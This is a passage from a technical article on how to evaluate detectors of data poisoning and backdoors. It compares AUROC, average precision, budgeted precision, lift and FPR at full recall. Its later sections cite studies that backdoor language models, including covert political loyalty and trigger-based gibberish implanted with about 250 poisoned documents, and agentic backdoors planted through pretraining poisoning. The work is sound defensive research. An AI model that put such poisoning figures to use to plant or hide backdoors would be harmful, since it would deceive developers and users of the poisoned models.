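A rule that always removes a fixed share of the data can't pass a test on a clean dataset. If the poisoning ratio for the whole dataset is guessed to be 5%, the 1.5-times rule removes 7.5% of the data, whether or not any of it is poisoned. A cutoff set at a percentile of clean scores has the same problem. PSBD's rule would remove a quarter of a clean dataset if training images and reference images scored alike. ASSET's rule doesn't remove a fixed share, but under the Gaussian assumption it would still flag about 1.3% of a clean dataset.

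Yang and colleagues ran SCR on the unpoisoned versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. No class passed the screen, so SCR removed nothing. This is much better than removing a fixed share of the data, but three datasets are a small sample. If SCR raised a false alarm on half of all clean datasets, it would still raise none on three in a row one time in eight.

An empty list also doesn't prove that a dataset is clean. SCR looks for a class that stands out from the others, and Yang and colleagues designed it for attacks with a single target class. An all-to-all attack spreads the poison over every class. The shifts could then be similar across classes, in which case no class would pass the screen and SCR would again remove nothing.

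## What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

A good score can still give poor results if the cutoff is badly chosen. Researchers therefore often compare detectors with a measure that needs no cutoff, usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. AUROC measures how well a score ranks poisoned examples above clean ones. A detector can have a very high AUROC even when most of the examples it flags are clean.

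### A curve, or a count of pairs

To draw a ROC curve, an evaluator starts with a cutoff so high that the detector flags nothing, then lowers it until the detector flags everything. Each cutoff gives one point, with the false positive rate (FPR) on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate (TPR) on the vertical axis. With a perfect score, the curve rises along the left edge to the top, then moves right, so the area under it is 1. With a random score, the curve stays near the diagonal, and the area is about 0.5.

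The same area is also the share of poisoned-clean pairs that the score puts in the right order. If $n_p$ poisoned examples have scores $s_i$ and $n_c$ clean examples have scores $r_j$, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_p n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_p}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\left(\mathbb{1}[s_i > r_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = r_j]\right)$$

where each bracketed term is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. A tie counts as half.

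Suppose SPC scores eight images, and the number of multipliers (out of eleven) at which each image keeps its predicted class is:

- poisoned: 11, 8, 4
- clean: 9, 8, 3, 1, 0

That makes 15 pairs. The poisoned image that scores 11 ranks above all five clean images, which gives 5. The one that scores 8 ranks above three, ties with one and ranks below one, which gives 3.5. The one that scores 4 ranks above three, which gives 3. The total is 11.5, so the AUROC is 11.5/15, or about 0.77.

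Ties matter more in a real test. SPC averages eleven yes-or-no answers, so it can take only twelve values, and the same is true of MSPC. With 50,000 images, thousands must share a score. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) describes three ways to handle ties: rank the positives first, rank the negatives first, or take the average. In the eight-image example, these give 0.80, 0.73 and 0.77. Saito and Rehmsmeier add that plotting tools normally use the average or the lower figure, so two papers could report different AUROCs for identical SPC scores.

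Some detectors, such as FLARE, flag examples without grading them. Their scores have only two values, so their AUROC reduces to $(\text{TPR} + 1 - \text{FPR})/2$. This puts them at a disadvantage against detectors with graded scores. For example, MSPC's AUROC against BadNets on CIFAR-10 is 0.95 with its full scores, but would be 0.92 if it reported only its flags.

### No cutoff and no poisoning ratio

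AUROC is useful here because the evaluator doesn't have to choose a cutoff for methods that lack one. Pal and colleagues used it to compare MSPC, which has a built-in cutoff, with four methods that have none.

AUROC also doesn't depend directly on the poisoning ratio, because the TPR uses only poisoned examples and the FPR only clean ones. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated three classifiers on 10,000 examples, of which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive. Each classifier's scores came from the same distributions at all three ratios, and its typical AUROC over 1,000 repeats didn't change.

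Real detectors don't always meet the condition in that simulation. Many of them train a model on the suspect data, so changing the poisoning ratio can change the scores themselves. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) ran spectral signatures on CIFAR-10 with a stamped square as the trigger. The AUROC fell from 0.93 at a poisoning ratio of 1% to 0.81 at 5% and 0.55 at 10%.

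Tamang doesn't explain the last figure, but the formula for the score may explain it. At a ratio of 10%, the target class contains 5,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned images, so the class average lies halfway between the two groups. Spectral signatures scores each image by its squared distance from that average, which gives both groups about the same score.

### A ranking that the defender can't use

A good ranking doesn't supply a usable cutoff. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but doctors following the usual 10% cutoff would then advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

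Comparing backdoor detectors by AUROC leaves out how each one sets its cutoff. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUROC was 0.9996, compared with 0.95 for MSPC. But STRIP needs clean images to set its cutoff, so a defender without any could rank the images almost perfectly but would have no rule for how many to flag.

AUROC also can't measure false alarms on an unpoisoned dataset, because there are no pairs of poisoned and clean examples to compare. Tamang ran activation clustering on clean CIFAR-10 five times, changing only the random seed. The method flagged no images in three runs, but 1,731 and 1,499 in the other two.

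### From two rates to precision

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write AUROC in a form that makes it easier to see how many clean examples get in the way. Ignoring ties,

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\text{FPR}(s)\right]$$

where $s$ is the score of a random poisoned example and $\text{FPR}(s)$ is the share of clean examples that score higher. An AUROC of 0.95 therefore means that, on average, 5% of the clean examples rank above a poisoned one. In the bird dataset from the first section, with 500 poisoned and 49,500 clean images, that is 2,475 clean images, or about five for every poisoned image in the dataset.

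Precision takes these numbers into account. In a dataset of $N$ examples with poisoning ratio $\pi$, a detector flags $\text{TPR}\cdot\pi N$ poisoned examples and $\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)N$ clean ones. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the precision formula from the first section. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a flagged example is poisoned:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

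The first fraction on the right depends on the detector and its cutoff. The second depends only on the poisoning ratio, and at a ratio of 1% it divides the odds by 99.

The table applies the precision formula to published results on CIFAR-10. The SCR row has no AUROC because Yang and colleagues report TPR and FPR instead in their main comparison.

| Detector and attack | Poisoning ratio | AUROC | TPR | FPR | Precision |
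|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSPC, BadNets | 10% | 0.95 | 100% | 15.6% | 42% |
| MSPC, Adaptive-Blend | 0.3% | 0.90 | 90.4% | 12% | 2% |
| SCR, BadNets | 1% | – | 98.2% | 1.02% | 49% |

MSPC's AUROC is only slightly lower against Adaptive-Blend than against BadNets, but its precision is about 19 times lower. In a set of 50,000 images, it would find about 136 of the 150 poisoned with Adaptive-Blend and flag nearly 6,000 clean ones. Precision falls because the poisoning ratio is lower. At a ratio of 0.3%, the TPR and FPR from the BadNets test would also give a precision of about 2%.

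SCR had a false positive rate of only 1.02%, but it flagged 505 clean images, slightly more than the 491 poisoned ones it detected. In the same test, SPECTRE had a false positive rate of 0.05% and a precision of about 95%, but only in an oracle setting.

For a list of suspects that is 90% poisoned, found with a TPR of 90% at a poisoning ratio of 1%, the FPR must be

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{0.9}{9}\cdot\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.1\%$$

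or about 50 clean images out of 49,500. On a ROC plot ten centimetres wide, this is the first tenth of a millimetre. Whatever the curve does in that strip can change the AUROC by at most 0.001. At the 0.05% ratio that Narcissus needs, the same precision would allow only two or three clean images on the list.

### Scores that point the wrong way

An AUROC below 0.5 means poisoned examples tend to score lower than clean ones. Pal and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.14 for STRIP against Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10. STRIP looks for predictions that stay confident when clean images are overlaid on the input, but Adaptive-Blend weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. The model's predictions may therefore be less confident on poisoned images than on clean ones, and may lose confidence more easily under the overlay.

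A score with an AUROC of 0.14 still carries information, because reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.86. But a defender without labels can't tell that it needs reversing, and reversing STRIP's score as a precaution would lower its AUROC against BadNets from 0.9996 to 0.0004. An evaluator who reported 0.86 would be using the true list of poisoned examples to choose the direction, which makes the test an oracle setting.

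Removing the images flagged by such a score can make the dataset slightly worse. SPC had an AUROC of 0.33 in the same test. With a cutoff of 0.5, it flagged 4.2% of the poisoned images and 18.2% of the clean ones. Removing them would take out about six poisoned images and 9,000 clean ones, raising the poisoning ratio from 0.30% to 0.35%.

A value slightly below or above 0.5 can also be chance. If a score is pure noise without ties, its AUROC has a standard deviation of

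$$\sqrt{\frac{n_p + n_c + 1}{12\,n_p n_c}}$$

With 150 poisoned images among 50,000, the AUROC of a worthless score has a standard deviation of 0.024, so STRIP's 0.14 is far too low to be due to chance. With 25 poisoned images, the standard deviation is 0.058, and a worthless score would reach 0.6 or more about one time in 25. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) found that random predictions average 0.5 at every ratio tested, but that a single run can reach about 0.75 by chance. The formula suggests that this variation depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on the ratio, and a large dataset can contain many poisoned examples even at a low ratio.

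### Partial AUROC and average precision

Two common alternatives give more weight to the top of the ranking. Partial AUROC uses only the part of the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate $f$. Dividing the area by the width of that part gives the average TPR over the range:

$$\frac{1}{f}\int_0^f \text{TPR}(u)\,du$$

where $\text{TPR}(u)$ is the TPR at a false positive rate of $u$. Some researchers rescale the result so that a random score still gets 0.5.

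Average precision takes each poisoned example in turn, lowers the cutoff just far enough to flag it, and averages the precision at those cutoffs:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{i=1}^{n_p}\text{precision}(s_i)$$

In the eight-image example, flagging only the image that scores 11 gives a precision of 1. Lowering the cutoff to 8 flags four images, two of them poisoned, for a precision of 0.5. Lowering it to 4 flags five, three of them poisoned, for a precision of 0.6. The average precision is the mean of these three values, 0.7. A random score would have an average precision close to the poisoned share of the data, so the baseline is about 0.01 when 1% of the data is poisoned, compared with 0.5 for AUROC.

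Average precision approximates the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which plots precision against recall (another name for TPR). Calculating the area by joining distant points with straight lines can greatly overstate it. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, give an example with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, in which the only measured point between the two ends of the curve has 2% recall and 100% precision. A straight line from that point to the end of the curve gives an area of 0.50, but the correct area is 0.031. A score like SPC's, which allows only a few different cutoffs, could leave similar gaps between points.

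Two hypothetical detectors show how far these measures can diverge on the bird dataset. Detector A gives its highest scores to 500 clean images and ranks all 500 poisoned ones directly below them. Detector B ranks 450 poisoned images first and scatters the other 50 evenly among the clean ones.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Average TPR up to an FPR of 10% | 89.9% | 90.5% |
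| Average TPR up to an FPR of 1% | 0% | 90% |
| Average precision | 0.31 | 0.90 |

Partial AUROC depends heavily on the chosen limit on the false positive rate. Richardson and colleagues used 10% in their simulations, where it separated two classifiers with the same full AUROC. On the bird dataset, the same limit allows 4,950 clean images to be flagged, and the two detectors score almost the same. A limit of 1% separates them completely, but choosing a sensible limit requires some idea of the poisoning ratio. Van Calster and colleagues similarly object that the tolerable false positive rate depends on how common the positives are.

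A gap between AUROC and average precision also appears in real detection results. Tamang poisoned 5% of a chest X-ray dataset and ran spectral signatures on it. In one run, the AUROC was 0.941, which his software labelled "excellent", but the average precision was 0.312.

### The dispute over imbalanced data

Many researchers conclude from results like this that AUROC is the wrong measure when positives are rare. Davis and Goadrich wrote that ROC curves can make performance look better than it is on such data, because a large change in the number of false positives barely changes the FPR. They constructed two rankings of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The ranking with the higher AUROC, 0.875, had an AUPRC of 0.038, while the other had an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514.

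They also proved that the measures can't disagree in this way unless the curves cross. On a given dataset, if one detector's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, its precision-recall curve is too.

Saito and Rehmsmeier tested five programs that search for microRNA genes on 13,555 candidates, of which 111 were real genes. RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but the best AUPRC, 0.106. They concluded that precision-recall plots are more informative than ROC plots on imbalanced data.

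Richardson and colleagues reply that class imbalance doesn't inflate AUROC, because AUROC doesn't change with imbalance. In their simulations, the same point on the same ROC curve gave a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. They attribute this drop to the dataset, not to a flaw in the classifier that the ROC curve doesn't show. They also tried to correct AUPRC for imbalance by subtracting the random baseline, dividing by it, or rescaling, but none of these worked because the effect of imbalance depends on the classifier.

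AUPRC's dependence on the poisoning ratio matters when averaging over several attacks. Pal and colleagues averaged AUROC over seven attacks with a poisoning ratio of 10% and one with 0.3%. Averaging AUPRC instead would combine seven tests in which a random score gets 0.1 with one in which it gets 0.003. When every detector is tested on the same poisoned dataset, though, this dependence isn't a problem and makes AUPRC more relevant to the defender's task.

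McDermott and colleagues argue that imbalance is the wrong basis for choosing between the two measures. They show that

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(s)}{\text{flagged}(s)}\right]$$

where $\text{flagged}(s)$ is the share of all examples that score above $s$. Apart from the fixed factor $1-\pi$, the only difference from AUROC is the division by $\text{flagged}(s)$, which is small near the top of the ranking and so makes false positives there count for more. If a clean example ranks directly above a poisoned one, swapping them raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are. It raises AUPRC more if they are near the top.

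They therefore recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive, as in choosing molecules for laboratory tests, and AUROC when missed positives are harmful, as in cancer screening. They found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data in general. Of these, 144 cited Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the precision-recall curve but never claimed that the area under it was the better summary.

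Backdoor detection could fall on either side of this division, depending on what the defender does with flagged images. If people must inspect each one, false positives waste their time, and detector B is much better because the first 450 images they check are all poisoned. If the defender discards flagged images without inspection, detector A, which has the higher AUROC, may be better. Discarding A's top 1,000 images removes all the poison along with 500 clean images. Discarding B's top 1,000 leaves about 50 poisoned images in the dataset, twice as many as Narcissus needs on CIFAR-10.

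The disagreement continues in recent work. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a classifier for imbalanced data, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the claim that AUROC can mislead. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on finding early cancer in the oesophagus, follows McDermott and colleagues in preferring neither measure and adds that neither shows the burden of false positives.

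That last objection applies to average precision as well as AUROC. Suppose one score ranks 250 of the 500 poisoned bird images first and the other 250 last, while a second score alternates clean and poisoned images until all 500 poisoned ones have appeared. Both have an average precision of about 0.5, though their AUROCs are 0.50 and 0.99. A defender who checks the top 250 images finds 250 poisoned ones with the first score and 125 with the second. A defender who discards the top 1,000 images misses 250 poisoned ones with the first score and none with the second.

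## Precision and recall at a fixed budget

A defender working through a ranked list of suspects has to stop partway, because inspecting images takes time and discarding them shrinks the training set. The budget $k$ is the number of examples the defender will inspect or discard, fixed before anyone sees the scores. An evaluator can then count the poisoned examples among the top $k$ and ignore the rest of the ranking.

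### Counting hits in the top k

Suppose a dataset contains $P$ poisoned examples, and $h$ of them are among the $k$ highest scores. Then

$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{h}{k}, \qquad \text{recall at } k = \frac{h}{P}$$

Recall at $k$ is the TPR at the cutoff that flags exactly $k$ examples. The number of hits can't exceed $k$ or $P$, which puts a ceiling on both measures:

$$\text{precision at } k \leq \min\left(1, \frac{P}{k}\right), \qquad \text{recall at } k \leq \min\left(1, \frac{k}{P}\right)$$

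A defender who discards 1,000 images from a dataset with 100 poisoned ones can't get a precision above 10%, and one who inspects only 20 images can't get a recall above 20%. Even a perfect result can look poor if it is reported without these limits.

On one dataset with one budget, $k$ and $P$ are constants, so precision and recall always rank detectors in the same order. Their harmonic mean, the $F_1$ score, also gives this order because it equals $2h/(k+P)$. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses $F_1$ to grade its detector. The relative severity of missing a poisoned example and selecting a clean one doesn't affect the order, because each extra hit reduces both mistakes by one. It does matter when the defender chooses $k$.

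Tied scores can make precision at a fixed budget unreliable. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested detectors on FLIP, an attack that changes only labels, so the poisoned examples are the relabelled images and none of them contains the trigger. One detector scores each image by how many of its 20 nearest neighbours have a different label, so only 21 scores are possible. In one test, 396 of the 50,000 images tied for the highest score, and the code ranked them in dataset order. Precision at a budget of 100 would then depend on that order, and would look excellent if the poisoned images came first.

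Giving tied examples their average value is fairer. If the budget has room for $r$ of $c$ tied examples, and $t$ of the $c$ are poisoned, the tied examples contribute $rt/c$ hits.

### Choosing k without the poisoning ratio

A defender can set a budget based on the time available for inspection or the amount of data they can lose. At five seconds per image, one person can inspect 600 images in 50 minutes. Someone willing to lose 2% of a 50,000-image dataset can discard 1,000 images. Neither calculation requires the number of poisoned images, whereas the quota in spectral signatures is based on a guess at that number.

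A budget also roughly fixes the false positive rate (FPR) when poison is rare. *Facade* (2024), on detecting insider threats, models a security team as analysts who audit a fixed share of events, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Since very few events are attacks, the share they audit nearly equals the FPR.

Setting $k$ to the true number of poisoned examples brings back the oracle setting. This choice is appealing because precision, recall and $F_1$ are then equal, with a maximum of 1, so a single score describes the result. Dey and Islam calculate this score for comparison with earlier work but never use it to decide what to delete. A round budget such as 5% of the data can leak the same information if the evaluator poisoned 5% of the data.

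The defender also has to decide whether to apply the budget to the whole dataset or class by class. In one of Dey and Islam's tests, the attacker relabelled 1,500 images, all but one of them as cats. With a single budget of 2,728 images for the whole dataset, SPECTRE flagged 2,372 images from other classes, and its recall was 23.3%. When the whole budget was applied to the cat class, recall was 80.5%.

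SPECTRE ranked images within the cat class very well. A recall of 23.3% is about 350 images, so nearly all of the 356 images it removed from that class were poisoned. But SPECTRE estimates what clean data looks like separately for each class, so its scores aren't comparable between classes. Giving every class an equal share of the budget avoids the comparison but wastes most of the budget on classes without poison. Using the whole budget on the poisoned class would require knowing which class the attack targets.

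### Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.95

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 100 are poisoned. Detector A ranks 90 poisoned examples first and scatters the other 10 at random among the clean ones. Detector B ranks 495 clean examples first (5% of the clean ones), then all 100 poisoned examples, then the remaining clean examples. Both have an AUROC of about 0.95. The table gives the number of poisoned examples in the top $k$. For A, this is an average over the random placements.

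| Budget $k$ | Highest possible | Random choice | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 90 | 0 |
| 500 | 100 | 5 | 90.4 | 5 |
| 600 | 100 | 6 | 90.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 90.9 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 50 | 95.0 | 100 |

At a budget of 100, A's precision is 90% and B's is 0%. At 600, A has found about 90 poisoned examples, for a precision of 15%, and B has found all the poisoned examples, for a precision of 17%. B overtakes A at a budget of 586. A researcher who chose a single budget to report after seeing the results could make either detector look better.

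Real detectors can behave like A. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) compares its method, AME, with SCAn at several levels of recall. AME's precision dropped sharply once recall passed a certain level, while SCAn's didn't. AME did especially well when there were very few poisoned examples. But AME starts from a test input that the model got wrong, so its user has already seen the attack succeed.

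Dey and Islam found a similar conflict between AUROC and performance at the top of the ranking. In an attack that made the model classify dogs as cats, Confident Learning, an established method for finding wrong labels, had an AUROC of 0.959 and an average precision of 0.35. Dey and Islam's own detector had an AUROC of 0.951 and an average precision of 0.73. Across four attacks, the two methods had nearly equal AUROCs, with Confident Learning higher in two, but Dey and Islam's detector had much higher average precision in all four.

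### Several budgets, and lift over chance

An evaluator can avoid relying on a single budget by plotting the number of hits against $k$. The budgets should cover the range that different defenders might use, perhaps from 0.1% to 10% of the data, and the evaluator should choose them before running the detectors. A logarithmic scale for $k$ keeps the small budgets readable. The plot should also include reference lines for the highest possible number of hits and for random choice.

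Lift expresses the comparison with random choice as a ratio. With $N$ examples in the dataset and a poisoning ratio of $\pi = P/N$,

$$\text{lift at } k = \frac{\text{precision at } k}{\pi} = \frac{\text{recall at } k}{k/N}$$

A random choice has a lift of 1 on average. In the two-detector example, at a budget of 100, A has a lift of 90 and B has a lift of 0. B first matches random choice at a budget of 500, where it has found 5 poisoned examples. At 600, B's lift is 16.7, the highest possible at that budget.

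Small counts make lift unreliable. If 1% of the data is poisoned and the budget is 100, a random selection would contain three or more poisoned examples about 8% of the time, so a lift of 3 could be luck.

Lift is useful when the poisoning ratio changes, because precision tends to fall with the ratio even if the detector is just as good. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained language models to covertly favour a particular politician under certain conditions. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations on a five-point scale of concern. The table covers the conversations that got the top rating.

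| Poisoning ratio | Poisoned among top-rated | Precision | Lift | Highest possible lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 5 of 7 | 71% | 5.7 | 8 |
| 6.25% | 3 of 5 | 60% | 9.6 | 16 |
| 3.125% | 1 of 3 | 33% | 10.7 | 32 |

Precision fell by half while lift nearly doubled, but both trends are uncertain with so few conversations. At the lowest ratio, three conversations picked at random would include a poisoned one 9% of the time. The highest possible lift also rises as poisoned conversations get rarer, so a higher lift at a lower ratio doesn't by itself mean the detector has improved.

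### A budget with nothing to find

On an unpoisoned dataset, precision is zero for every detector that flags anything, and recall and lift are undefined because both formulas divide by zero. If every detector must flag exactly $k$ examples, all $k$ are clean, so the test can't distinguish between detectors.

The test is informative if the budget is a maximum, so that the detector may return a shorter list and the evaluator reports its length. SCR would then get credit for returning an empty list on three unpoisoned datasets, while spectral signatures would fill any budget no larger than its own quota. If the defender discards examples without inspecting them, the evaluator should also report how many each class loses, since removing 500 images from one class harms that class more than removing 50 from each of ten classes harms any of them.

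A defender who finds no poison at the top of the list learns something only if the detector is precise at that budget. If detector A's top 100 images were all clean, that would be good evidence that the dataset contains no attack of the kind A can find. The same result from detector B would not be evidence, because its top 100 are clean whether or not the dataset is poisoned.

### Confirming an attack or cleaning a dataset

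Defenders who mainly want to know whether anyone has attacked them need high precision at a small budget and can accept low recall. *Facade* concentrates on the top of the ranking because one confirmed attack event starts an investigation that can find the rest. Lamerton and Roger also argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to begin investigating. A is an excellent detector for this purpose, while B is useless at any budget below 496.

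This assumes that people recognise poison when they see it. *Facade* makes this assumption explicitly to keep its model simple, but it can fail badly with images. The inspectors Zeng and colleagues recruited missed most of the poisoned images in clean-label attacks. At the same error rates, inspectors would reject at most 13 or 14 of A's top 100, although 90 are poisoned. They would reject about nine if all 100 were clean. Laying the images side by side might help, because a repeated patch is easier to notice in a group. A defender who suspects a particular patch can also stamp it on other images and see whether the model's predictions change.

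Cleaning a dataset requires high recall with a loss of clean examples that the defender can accept, and for this purpose B is better at budgets of 586 or more. An evaluator can also fix the recall and count the clean examples lost, as Dey and Islam did at a recall of 90%. Their detector compares each image with the average image of every class, using representations from DINOv2, a public image model trained without the dataset's labels.

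| Detector | Clean images lost, truck-to-deer attack | Clean images lost, dog-to-cat attack |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages in DINOv2 | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Never reached 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Never reached 90% |

The three older detectors removed an equal share of every class, up to half of it, so most of the images they removed came from classes with little or no poison. SPECTRE's figure is also somewhat too high. It had removed 10,000 images by that point, including 1,445 poisoned ones, for a recall of 96%. A smaller cut might have reached 90%, but that wouldn't close a gap of more than a hundredfold. On the dog-to-cat attack, SPECTRE was roughly competitive when Dey and Islam gave it the target class, reaching a recall of 82.8% while removing 1,739 clean images.

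Only an evaluator can use this measure, because a defender who doesn't know $P$ can't tell when recall has reached 90%. The result therefore has to be reported with the budget that produced it, which was 1,419 images for the DINOv2 detector in the truck-to-deer attack and 3,432 in the dog-to-cat attack.

### The last poisoned example

The strictest version of this test requires the detector to find every poisoned example. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the false positive rate (FPR) at a 100% true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of clean examples flagged when the cutoff is just low enough to flag every poisoned one.

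AUROC is 1 minus the average of $\text{FPR}(s)$, the share of clean examples that score above a poisoned one. FPR at 100% TPR takes the maximum instead:

$$\text{FPR at 100\% TPR} = \max_s \text{FPR}(s)$$

A detector can have a near-perfect AUROC and still rank many clean examples above some poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues tested their detector, CASCADE, on about 3.3 million captioned images of the kind used to train CLIP, with 0.5% of them poisoned. Against BadNets, its AUROC was 0.9999 and its FPR at 100% TPR was 3.54%. This means that about 330 clean image-caption pairs ranked above a poisoned pair on average, but roughly 116,000 ranked above the lowest-ranked poisoned pair.

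Two older detectors also ranked differently depending on the measure. CLIPScore, which scores how well a caption matches its image, had a higher average AUROC over nine attacks than the density-based DAO (0.961 versus 0.929). But to find every poisoned pair, CLIPScore had to flag 45.8% of the clean pairs, while DAO had to flag 7.9%.

Some of the DAO figures can't be right, because the AUROC and FPR reported for the same test contradict each other. The FPR at 100% TPR is the maximum FPR across all TPR levels, and 1 minus AUROC is the average, so AUROC must be at least 1 minus the FPR at 100% TPR. For DAO against BadNets, Chen and colleagues report an FPR of 2.06%, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.979, but they report 0.953. Against Blended, the FPR of 3.33% implies at least 0.967, but they report 0.845. The comparison with CLIPScore still holds. Even with a perfect AUROC in both tests,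 DAO's average would be only 0.952, and even with an FPR of 100% in both, its average would be 29.5%.

A bigger drawback is that the measure depends on a single example. A detector that ranks 99 of 100 poisoned examples first and the other one last has an FPR of 100% at full recall, and an AUROC of 0.99. The straggler may not even matter, since a trigger sometimes fails to take effect on a particular image. Relaxing the requirement slightly can change the picture completely, as it does for detector A:

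| TPR required | FPR of detector A | FPR of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 5% |
| 95% | 45% | 5% |
| 100% | 91% | 5% |

The FPR at 100% TPR also depends on the number of poisoned examples. Suppose a detector always ranks nine-tenths of the poisoned examples above every clean one and places the rest at random. With 10 poisoned examples, one is placed at random, and the FPR at 100% TPR averages 50%. With 100 it averages 91%, and with 1,000 it averages 99%, although the detector is equally good each time. Reporting the FPR at 90%, 95% and 100% TPR together shows whether a poor result comes from a few low-ranked poisoned examples or from the whole ranking.

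### 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

A fixed budget is awkward when the dataset is huge and the attack is small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents to the training data that were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred of these documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

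Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. But for the backdoor it tested, the poisoning ratio is a poor measure of the danger. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The table shows what two apparently strict limits would mean if clean documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, the same as the poisoned ones, and the detector found all 250 poisoned documents.

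| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Documents, roughly | 7.1 million | 155 million |
| Documents in a 1% budget | 71,000 | 1.55 million |
| Precision at that budget, at most | 0.35% | 0.016% |
| Clean documents flagged at an FPR of 0.1% | 7,100 | 155,000 |
| Precision at that FPR, at most | 3.4% | 0.16% |

For the largest model, an FPR of 0.1% means more than 600 false alarms for each poisoned document. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the FPR would have to be about 0.00016%. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem for attacks on the document collections that language models search.

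Whether this rules out a detector depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. At a minute each, reading the 1.55 million documents in a 1% budget would take one person about 13 working years. Discarding them would remove 2.6 billion of the corpus's 260 billion tokens, which many developers could probably accept, so a precision of 0.016% can be acceptable for this use if recall is high. A random 1% of the corpus would contain only two or three of the 250 poisoned documents.

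A recall percentage can mislead because the danger depends on how many poisoned documents remain. A recall of 60% would cut 250 poisoned documents to 100, which was too few to implant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' tests. If the attacker had planted 1,000, cutting them to 100 would take a recall of 90%. An evaluator should therefore report the number of poisoned documents missed as well as the share found.

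*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that filters need near-perfect recall. The paper describes planting a backdoor in models trained to run commands on a computer. In one training run, 2,500 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens left a weak backdoor, which worked on 1.4% of test prompts when the model had 32 tries at each. With 500,000 poisoned documents, it worked on 20%. A filter would need a recall of 99.5% to reduce 500,000 poisoned documents to 2,500, and some of the backdoor might still remain.

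Confirming an attack on such a corpus could take much less work than cleaning it. One person could read the 100 highest-scored documents in an afternoon. If one of them were poisoned, precision would be only 1%, but lift would be about 6,200.

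## Whether removing the flagged examples stops the backdoor

The defender mainly cares whether the trained model has a backdoor, which detection rates don't measure directly. The most direct test is to delete everything the detector flagged, train a new model from scratch on the rest, and measure its attack success rate (ASR) and its clean accuracy on ordinary test images. Pan and colleagues call this the downstream evaluation, and they call measuring TPR and FPR the upstream evaluation.

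A method can find most of the poisoned examples and still not stop the backdoor, because a few missed examples may be enough to preserve it. In Pan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, spectral signatures found 95.6% of the BadNets images, yet the retrained model still assigned 48.4% of triggered test images to the target class. False positives can also reduce accuracy on clean images. Activation clustering flagged 40.1% of the clean images in the same test, and clean accuracy fell to 76.9%, from 93.4% without any defence.

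The FPR doesn't predict how much accuracy the model will lose. Spectral signatures flagged 16.6% of the clean images in the WaNet test, and accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points. MSPC flagged slightly fewer in Pal and colleagues' BadNets test, but accuracy fell by seven points. The two tests used different training recipes, but the loss is probably also larger when most of the false positives come from one class, as may be the case with MSPC.

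### High detection rates, working backdoors

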